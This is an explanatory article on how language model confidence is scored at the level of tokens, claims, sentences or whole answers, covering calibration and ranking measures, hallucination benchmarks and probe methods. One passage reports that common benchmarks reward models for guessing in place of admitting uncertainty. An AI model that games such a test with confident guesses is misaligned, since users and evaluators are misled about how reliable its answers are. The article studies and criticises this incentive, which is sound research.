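# Choosing the unit of assertion when measuring language model confidence: tokens, claims, sentences and whole answers

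## What a confidence score is attached to

Some of what language models write is false, and a false statement usually reads as fluently as a true one. Researchers therefore try to give text a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that tracks how likely the text is to be correct. To test the score, they also need a judgement of whether the text was right. The score and the judgement both apply to a unit of text, which may be a single word, a factual claim, a sentence or a whole answer.

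The choice of unit can change the verdict on the same text. Take this short answer to a question about Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris in 1934.

Curie actually died at the Sancellemoz sanatorium in Passy, in eastern France, but the rest of the answer is true. A grader who marks the answer as a whole must mark it wrong, while one who marks each sentence finds one right and one wrong. If the answer is split into atomic claims, which are short statements meant to carry one piece of checkable information each, four-fifths of them are right. The confidences below are invented for illustration.

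| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.99 | yes |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | 0.95 | yes |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | 0.99 | yes |
| Marie Curie died in Paris | 0.70 | no |
| Marie Curie died in 1934 | 0.90 | yes |

### Where the numbers come from

Models process text as tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at roughly three-quarters of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. For an answer made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, written in response to a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole string is the product of the steps:

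$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as a string gets longer. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of about 0.04. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.9 and lets them compare long strings with short ones.

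Language models produce token probabilities as they generate text, but these measure how likely a string is to come next, not how likely it is to be true. If the model might equally have written "in the French capital", the probability of "Paris" drops although the claim is the same. Raw values also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes this to training, which rewards predicting the next token, not judging a finished response. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, kept each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the context in which they measured the probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the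 prompt that had originally produced the answer.

A second source is verbalised confidence, where the prompt asks the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This needs no access to the model's internals and works for any unit that fits in a question. But the stated probabilities are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and when Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Models also signal doubt without numbers, by hedging or refusing to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists such behaviour as a separate source, though someone has to interpret a hedge before it can be used in a formula.

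The remaining source is agreement among repeated samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) put the same question to a model many times and used a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" were grouped together. The share of samples in the largest group was the confidence. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, these shares matched accuracy well when the models replied in a word or a sentence. They no longer matched it reliably after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

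Long answers rarely agree or disagree as wholes, so the comparison moves down to their parts. In one family of methods that Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the confidence of a claim $s$ is its average support across $m$ fresh answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

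Here $\eta$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how far one text supports another, usually from a model trained to recognise when one statement follows from another. If seven of ten newly generated biographies clearly put Curie's death in Paris and the other three do not, the claim scores about 0.7. The score measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, and a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time.

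### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if, among all the units that receive confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out to be correct. This is a property of a collection of units, never of one. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ units into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

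$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ECE depends on the bins. In the Curie table, it is 0.106 with a single bin (mean confidence 0.906, accuracy 0.8) and 0.174 with ten bins of equal width, though five claims are far too few for a real estimate. The unit also affects the ECE through $N$. When researchers pool claims from many answers, an answer with forty claims counts twenty times as much as an answer with two.

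The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct unit and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Curie claims score 0.101, and nearly all of that comes from Paris.

Ranking is a separate property: whether correct units get higher confidence than incorrect ones, whatever the absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect item are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. Ties count half, so a score that never varies gets 0.5, the level of chance. The Curie claims get a perfect 1 because the one false claim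 has the lowest confidence of the five.

A score can do well on one property and badly on the other. Suppose a model makes ten claims and five are right. The table compares three ways of scoring them. The example follows a case in *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), and the Brier and AUROC values are calculated from the definitions above.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
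| 0.5 to every claim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to right claims, 0.25 to wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 1 to right claims, 0 to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The score in the middle row finds every error but has the worst ECE of the three. Its calibration is easy to fix, because mapping 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0 produces the bottom row, whereas no rescaling can make a constant score informative. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to find errors, and it ranks the three sensibly, but it doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

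In practice, a well-calibrated model can still be mediocre at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5 per cent by withholding the least confident answers, they also had to withhold 52 per cent of the correct ones. The AUROC values they gathered from the literature on factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 they had to withhold about 28 per cent of the correct answers.

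In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested confidence scores against correctness. Of those, 81 reported only ranking measures, not calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports on nine recent models.

When an answer contains several units, AUROC can be computed in two ways. Pooled AUROC compares units from all answers together, while within-answer AUROC compares only units of the same answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls these "macro" and "micro" respectively. Suppose the answer to an easy question has ten claims, nine of them right, all scored 0.9, and the answer to a hard question has ten claims, five of them right, all scored 0.5. Calibration is perfect, and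 pooled AUROC is 0.74, which is respectable by the standards of the literature. Within each answer, AUROC is only 0.5, because every claim has the same score whether it is right or wrong. The scores therefore can't help an editor find the errors in the hard answer.

### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is the share of counted units that are wrong or unsupported, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the unit. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* plots two such rates on one axis labelled "Hallucination Rate". For the model o3, 12.7 per cent of claims were incorrect, and 22.0 per cent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

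The error rate also depends on whether refusals are included in the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* counts whole answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and includes refusals in the total. Measured this way, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26 per cent of the time and o4-mini 75 per cent. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, while o4-mini declined only 1 per cent. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rates were about 54 and 76 per cent, a much smaller difference.

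Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated without appropriate qualification. Under their definition, a false claim such as "she probably died in Paris" might not count if the hedge reflected real uncertainty in the model. The more common definition, used here, counts any wrong or unsupported unit.

### Split, score, aggregate

Methods that score the parts of a long answer share a pipeline, which Bouchard and colleagues formalize. A decomposition function $\delta$ splits a response into a set of units. A scoring function $c$ gives each unit a confidence between 0 and 1. An aggregation function $A$ combines these scores into one confidence for the response.

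Splitting the Curie answer gives the five claims in the first table, and scoring gives each claim a confidence. A cut-off of 0.75 would flag only the claim about Paris. Aggregation is less settled. The mean of the five confidences is 0.91, the minimum is 0.70 and the product is 0.59, and the scores alone don't determine which is the right confidence for the whole answer.

Methods also differ in how they split an answer. Amit and colleagues cut the token sequence at fixed boundaries, so that every unit is a run of consecutive tokens the model wrote, and combine the token probabilities within each run. Claim-based methods usually have a language model, called the decomposer, rewrite the answer as separate statements. The claim "Marie Curie died in 1934", for example, appears nowhere in the original text. Its subject comes from the first sentence, and it shares the verb "died" with the claim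 about Paris. A rewritten claim is easier to check, but the model being measured did not write it, so it is unclear which token probabilities belong to it.

### Scored, labelled, acted on

An evaluation has three units, though people often speak of only one. The unit scored is the text that the confidence number describes. The unit labelled is the text that a verifier (a person, a model or a program) marks right or wrong. The unit acted on is whatever someone then publishes, edits, withholds or sends for review.

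When the first two differ, the measurements can be badly wrong. If the five Curie confidences stay the same but each claim inherits the label of its sentence, only two of the five count as right, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. If each claim inherits the label of the whole answer, none counts as right and AUROC is undefined. Mean confidence is 0.91 in every case, but measured accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0. An evaluator could therefore report that the same model is overconfident by 0.11, 0.51 or 0.91, depending on which unit the labels come from.

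Kim and Kang explicitly require the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question. They also tested what happens when this rule is broken. When they scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, using the prompt that had produced the model's answer, the token score fell by 0.458 on average. Their test used short answers, where a mismatch is easy to notice. It is easier to miss in long answers, where the probability can come from the word "Paris" while the label applies to the whole sentence containing it.

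Researchers often cannot control which unit of text people or systems act on. A chatbot that can only send or withhold a reply acts on whole answers, so it needs a rule for combining the scores of smaller units. An editor can delete a wrong claim, such as "in Paris" in an answer about Curie's birth, and keep the rest. A reader who wants only the year can use the same answer unchanged. Deriving scores for the parts from a score for the whole answer is harder than combining them. Copying the answer's score onto every claim leaves the claims tied, which makes within-answer AUROC exactly 0.5.

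Four units have serious defenders: the whole answer, the token or short span, the atomic claim, and the sentence or other passage long enough to keep its context. Their defenders disagree about how much error rates change with the unit, whether the number of claims counted must depend on how they are split, and whether confidence becomes more or less reliable as the unit shrinks. They also disagree about which unit best serves the people and systems that use the answer.

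## The case for scoring the whole answer

The whole answer is the natural unit when a question asks for a single fact, such as the year of Marie Curie's birth, because the reply is either right or wrong. A grader needs only a reference answer, and doesn't have to decide how many claims the reply contains or rely on a decomposer, whose mistakes would affect the score. The confidence, the label and the decision to send the reply all apply to the same piece of text.

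The argument also applies to much longer outputs, as long as people or machines use them whole. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, made this argument about semantic parsing, the task of turning an instruction in ordinary language into a program. Their models wrote commands for digital assistants and queries for databases. If a system's confidence in its program is well calibrated, it can run the program when confidence is high and ask the user for clarification when it is low. A single wrong line can delete the wrong file, even if the rest of the program is correct. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme considered calibration over the complete program the most relevant kind for safety, because the computer will run all of it.

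Their models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but their method of measuring token confidence shows a lasting difficulty with smaller units. To test a model on a given token, they fed it the correct program up to that point, because after an early mistake the later tokens no longer line up with the reference. The results therefore measure how well a model continues a correct program, not how often it writes one.

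Scoring a whole program still requires a definition of "correct". Two database queries can list the same conditions in a different order and return the same result, yet comparing their text marks one of them wrong. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme scored one model's whole queries both ways, and the model looked less overconfident when they ran the queries on test databases than when they compared the text.

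### Faults that belong to no single part

An answer can fail even if every claim in it is true. A travel plan might combine a real train that arrives at 10:40 with a real connection that leaves the same station at 10:25, so the traveller would miss the second train. Checking claims separately can also miss contradictions. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so a perfect verifier would reject at least one, but a verifier who checks each claim separately against incomplete sources may accept both. Someone who reads the whole answer is more likely to notice the contradiction.

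Omissions are even harder to catch when scoring smaller units, because a missing claim has no text to score. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test in a coding index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, links the drop to responses that left out key facts more often. Every claim in such a response can still be correct. Graders can detect the omission only if they know what a complete answer contains, which in practice often means using a checklist. They then still score part by part, but the parts come from the required answer rather than the model's text.

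Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes several current benchmarks that combine a detailed checklist with a single verdict. In GDP.pdf, which tests answers about long professional documents, a response must meet every criterion to pass. In FrontierCode 2.0, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

### Right, wrong or no answer

Scoring whole answers also gives abstention a clear meaning, because the model either answers the question or declines. Adam Kalai and three co-authors built on this in the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, where they count a response as a hallucination if it contains any plausible falsehood.

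The paper's main criticism is that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none. The paper compares two hypothetical models. One signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. The other is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, and it gets the higher score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

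OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and giving partial credit for appropriate doubt. It wants the main benchmarks to be scored this way, since adding a few hallucination tests would do little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

Some arithmetic shows how a penalty connects to confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

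$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

points from giving it. This is positive when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 point, it pays above a confidence of 0.5, and with a penalty of 9 points, only above 0.9. The relevant $p$ is the probability that the whole answer earns the point, so a model needs a good estimate at exactly this level.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, sets the penalty at 1. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The model works without search or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being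 wrong.

A second model then puts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are:

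$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100 per cent, although only a tenth of its answers are wrong.

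Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. A tilde marks figures calculated from the published ones with the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~5% | 11% | 54 |
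| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~22% | ~69% | 46 |

The last two models have the same net score. Fable 5.1 got about 20 more questions in every hundred right than Argon did, and about 20 more wrong. The formula gives these differences equal weight, so they cancel out. That may suit someone looking for ideas to check, but not someone looking up drug doses. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components in its overall index of model ability. It reported a hallucination rate of 59 per cent in November for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

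Fixing the unit removes one source of variation in these rates, but they still depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that for version 1.1 it removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones. Argon's hallucination rate was 15 per cent on the earlier set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4 per cent on the new one. GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50 per cent.

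Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get a net score of 0 by never answering, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, when the best score was 4.8. The leading models now score around 50, so this loophole no longer produces a competitive score. A more lasting limitation is that the test collects no confidence numbers. An abstention shows only that the model did not answer, not whether its confidence was 5 or 45 per cent, so nobody can calculate a calibration error or an AUROC from these results.

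### Answers that are partly right

Scoring the whole answer works best when the answer is short or when one error ruins it, but many long answers are still useful with an error in them. Under a strict rule, the Curie biography gets the same mark as one that invents her whole life. The rule also becomes less informative as answers get longer. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a five-claim answer has a 90 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a hundred-claim answer only 13 per cent. As answers grow longer still, nearly all of them fail, and a calibrated confidence would be close to zero for most.

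Whole answers can be scored without labelling each one simply right or wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models*, treat both correctness and confidence as distributions over a range of scores. If a grader marks biographies from 0 to 5, a model might put a probability of 0.3 on a 5, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.1 on a 3. Its expected mark is 4.2, or 84 per cent. Another answer might have a 0.84 chance of a 5 and a 0.16 chance of a 0, which gives the same expected mark. A single confidence number can't distinguish these answers, but the distributions show that the first probably needs a small correction and that the second is probably perfect but may be worthless.

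Huang and colleagues obtained these confidences from agreement among repeated samples and from the model's evaluation of its own answer. Sampling did especially well on datasets of factual questions. Larger models were not always better calibrated. The researchers also proposed three calibration measures, which complemented one another, and used the confidences to choose which long answers to give within a limited budget for model calls.

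Their approach addresses the complaint that whole-answer scoring ignores partial success, but it doesn't show an editor where the error is. An answer could get the same expected mark of 4 out of 5 whether it has the wrong place of death or the wrong number of Nobel Prizes. Someone also has to decide what a 4 means. If it means that four-fifths of the claims are right, the grader has to count claims, and whole-answer scoring no longer avoids the need for a decomposer. A grader could give an overall mark instead, but two graders may weigh the same mistake differently.

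For some work, partial credit would be a mistake. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each document against its sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. A stricter rule that failed a document for any falsehood would also penalize harmless errors.

### Combining the confidences of the parts

The simplest way to get a confidence for a whole answer is to ask the model how confident it is in the finished text. Developers who already have confidences for the parts can combine them instead. For the five Curie claims, the product of the confidences was 0.59, the minimum 0.70 and the mean 0.91. These numbers differ because they estimate different things. To see how, suppose each confidence is the probability that its claim is right.

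The mean probability is the expected share of correct claims. Five claims with these probabilities will contain 4.53 correct ones on average, or 91 per cent. This holds whether or not the errors are related, because expected values add. The mean is therefore a sound estimate of factual precision, but not of the chance that the whole answer is right.

The answer can't be entirely right unless its least likely claim, the one about Paris, is right, so the probability that it's entirely right is at most the minimum, 0.70. It equals 0.70 only if the other four claims are right whenever the claim about Paris is.

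The probability that the whole answer is right also has a lower bound, because the chance of at least one error can't be greater than the sum of the five chances of error. That sum is 0.47, so the probability is at least 0.53. The mean of 0.91 is far above the possible range of 0.53 to 0.70.

The product of 0.59 falls inside the range, and it is exact if the errors are independent. More generally, write $A_k$ for "claim $k$ is right". Then it is always true that

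$$P(\text{all right}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The probability that every claim in an answer is right is the probability that the first is right, multiplied by the probability that each later claim is right given that all the earlier ones are. Token probabilities can be multiplied in the same way because each is conditioned on the earlier tokens. Claim confidences usually come from separate checks, so multiplying them is valid only if knowing that some claims are right would not change the probability of the others.

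Multiplying claim confidences also magnifies small calibration errors. If a model gives each of ten independent claims a confidence of 0.95, but each has a 0.90 probability of being true, the product is 0.60 when it should be 0.35.

Dependence can matter even more. Take ten claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9.

| How the errors fall | Chance that all ten claims are right |
|---|---|
| Always together | 0.90 |
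| In 5% of answers the model describes the wrong person and every claim fails; the remaining errors are independent | 0.55 |
| Independently | 0.35 |
| Never together | 0 |

The second row is the most realistic for a biography, where confusing two people with the same name can make everything that follows wrong. The last row can occur when a user asks for ten winners of a prize that only nine people have won. If the model names all nine and adds someone who didn't win, exactly one of its ten claims is wrong every time.

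In all four rows, each claim is right 90 per cent of the time, so a calibration test on the pooled claims would give the same perfect result. Yet the chance of a fully correct answer ranges from 0 to 0.90. A researcher can tell the cases apart only by recording which errors occur in the same answer, which amounts to labelling the whole answers too. Perhaps the strongest technical argument for scoring whole answers is that even perfectly calibrated confidence in each claim does not determine confidence in the full answer.

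The choice of rule also affects how answers of different lengths compare. If the Curie biography had ten more claims, all easy and scored at 0.99, the mean would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, the minimum would stay at 0.70 and the product would fall to 0.53. Adding claims can raise the mean but can never make the whole answer more likely to be right, so a system that ranks answers by mean confidence may favour padding. In programs, brackets and other easily predicted tokens also raise the mean. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme preferred the minimum for this reason, and it was much better calibrated than the mean for two of the three models they compared.

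### The preface paradox

A model can be almost sure of every claim in an answer and also almost sure that the answer contains a mistake, which may seem strange. The philosopher David Makinson described the human version in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but in the preface accepts responsibility for the errors that surely remain. These beliefs can't all be true, because the preface is wrong if every statement in the book is right, but Makinson considered the author rational.

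The tension eases when degrees of confidence replace outright belief. If a book makes 300 independent statements and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of errors is three and the chance of no errors is about 5 per cent. The author can therefore be 99 per cent confident in each statement and 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake, without inconsistency. The 5 per cent figure depends on the statements being independent. If all 300 rested on one document that was either genuine or forged, the chance of a book with no errors could be as high as 99 per cent.

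A language model's long answer is in the same position as the book. A rule that accepts any claim with confidence above 0.9 would pass all 300 statements, but the same cut-off applied to the book as a whole would block it. This can happen even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases. Publishers print such books anyway, because most readers rely on only a few of the statements at a time.

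## The case for scoring tokens and spans

Someone who opens a biography of Marie Curie to find out when she died needs a confidence score for that date, not for the whole book. A language model's token probabilities are already that fine-grained, and keeping them takes almost no extra work. They are available before the sentence is complete, so a system could pause and look up a doubtful date before anyone sees it. They are also attached to the words the model wrote, so nobody has to split the answer into claims first, and they can be used to locate a single doubtful word, such as "Paris", in an otherwise correct sentence.

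Checking claims against outside sources is much slower than scoring tokens or spans. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

### What a token probability measures

A token probability measures how likely a wording is to come next, so truth is only one of the things that affect it.

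Alternative wordings lower a token's probability. Liang and colleagues note that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. A model that is equally likely to write either gives the first token of each a probability of about 0.5, however reliably it gets the price right. The choice of which fact to state first has the same effect. After "She died in", a model that can correctly give both the place and the year may still split its probability between them.

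An earlier mistake can raise the probability of a wrong token. Suppose a biography gives Curie's year of birth as 1876 instead of 1867, and then says that she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, at the age of 27. She was 36, but 27 follows from the wrong birth year by subtraction, so a competent model will give it a probability close to 1. Amit and colleagues found that errors do spread in long outputs, and that the correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered more than that of the last few items.

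A raw token probability can therefore be low for a true statement and high for a false one. Researchers have tried several ways to get a better signal of factual accuracy from the same computation.

### Averaging over a span

The simplest is to average over a span, a run of consecutive tokens such as a name or a date. The usual average is the geometric mean, the same $T$-th root that makes long and short answers comparable, taken over the tokens of the span $s$ alone:

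$$c(s) = \Bigl(\prod_{t \in s} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Bigr)^{1/|s|}$$

If the tokens of "died in Paris" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.4, the span's score is their geometric mean, 0.71. In a twelve-token sentence whose other eleven tokens have a probability of 0.98 each, the score rises to 0.91, which is high enough to hide the doubt about "Paris". Taking the minimum avoids this dilution, but then one unusual choice of word can decide the result. As a compromise, *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) proposes averaging over each pair of neighbouring words and using the lowest of these averages.

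Span averages can also give confidences to claims that a decomposer has rewritten. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, did this in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo extracts the claims from a long answer, each as a full sentence.
2. A second prompt asks GPT-3.5-turbo which words of the answer each claim came from. Because the model may paraphrase them, a program then picks the sentence of the answer that shares the longest string with its reply.
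3. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the matched text becomes the claim's confidence.
4. GPT-4 marks the claim correct if passages retrieved from Wikipedia support it.

The second step assigns token probabilities to each rewritten claim, but only crudely. In the Curie answer, the claims about the two prizes, Paris and 1934 all come from one sentence. If each claim is matched to that whole sentence, all three get the same confidence, so the false one doesn't score lower than the others. The procedure also needs a decomposer, which token scoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

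LitCab is meant to improve the underlying probabilities by adding a single layer, with fewer than 2 per cent as many parameters as the model, that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. Liu and colleagues trained the layer to make correct text more probable than incorrect text, so unlike a simple rescaling, it can change the ranking. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the average ECE by as much as 30 per cent.

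### Discounting the wording

Averaging reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. They distinguish uncertainty about which kind of claim to make next, about how to phrase it, and about the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact should count against a claim. They compute their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), using the words the model might have written instead.

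Suppose a biography contains the sentence "She graduated in painting". All the words except the year come from an example in the paper. The probabilities are invented.

| Possible next word | Probability | Compared with "painting" |
|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.40 | the word written |
| art | 0.20 | same meaning here |
| 1912 | 0.25 | a different kind of claim |
| sculpture | 0.10 | contradicts it |
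| acting | 0.05 | contradicts it |

CCP adds up the probability of the words that keep the meaning, and divides it by the probability of all the words that make the same kind of claim:

$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{0.40 + 0.20}{0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05} = 0.80$$

The raw probability of "painting" was only 0.40. Three-quarters of the other 0.60 had little to do with doubt about her subject, because 0.25 was for giving the year first and 0.20 was for "art", which would have meant much the same.

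Fadeeva and colleagues sort the alternatives by substituting each of the ten most likely words into the claim and running a small model that judges whether one statement follows from another. If the new version implies the original, the word counts as having the same meaning. If the new version contradicts the original, the word counts as a rival answer. If it does neither, CCP ignores the word. Function words such as "in" get a score of 1. Multiplying the scores of all the words gives the claim's confidence.

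In tests on biographies of famous people, CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four models in English, against 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product of token probabilities. The labels for these tests came from FActScore, an automatic checker that consults Wikipedia. On 100 claims that people had checked by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and FActScore only 0.72. A hundred claims from one older model, Vicuna 13B, is thin evidence, but it is striking that CCP could compete with FActScore without access to Wikipedia. Individual scores could still be very wrong. CCP rightly gave high uncertainty, 0.82 out of 1, to a claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 (it was 2 October), but it gave the maximum of 1.0 to a true claim about Werner Heisenberg's directorship of a Max Planck institute.

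The extra computation added 3 to 8 per cent to the running time, excluding the work of splitting the text and matching claims to words, which the researchers did with OpenAI's models. They could not match about 5 per cent of Vicuna's claims. They did not test calibration.

CCP also doesn't correct for earlier mistakes, because it still takes the preceding text as given. After the wrong birth year, "27" would keep its high score. When the answer is supposed to follow a source document, one remedy is to check how well the source supports each word. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a method that hides a word of the output and measures how confidently a model can recover it from the source. If the source gives "four to fifteen" and the summary has "twenty", "twenty" should be hard to recover.

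### Reading the model's internal state

Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. These may contain information about whether the model knows a fact that the final probabilities obscure. A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract it. For the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$, a linear probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

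where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. Here a high $p_i$ means that the token probably belongs to a hallucination.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities over claims because an entity has a definite place in the token sequence. To get training examples, they asked five open models thousands of questions that call for detailed answers, including some about legal cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinated.

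A wrong entity can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be the mistake. For this reason, all the tokens of an entity had the same label at the start of training, and the training objective gradually shifted to the entity's highest token score. The tests also used that maximum.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact tests long factual answers, HealthBench tests long medical answers of a kind not in the training data, and TriviaQA tests short answers.

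| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity (how improbable the chosen token was) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy (how widely the probability was spread) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy (how far ten fresh samples differ in meaning) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

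LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers, improve detection but can change what the model writes unless training also penalises such changes. The linear probe does not change the model and still performed much better than the other signals on long answers. The simple signals did much better on TriviaQA, where token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92) for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. That fits the idea that raw token probabilities work best when there is little to be uncertain about besides the answer itself.

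The AUROC values pool entities from many answers, so part of the probes' lead could come from distinguishing difficult questions from easy ones. The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the entities they had left unchanged.

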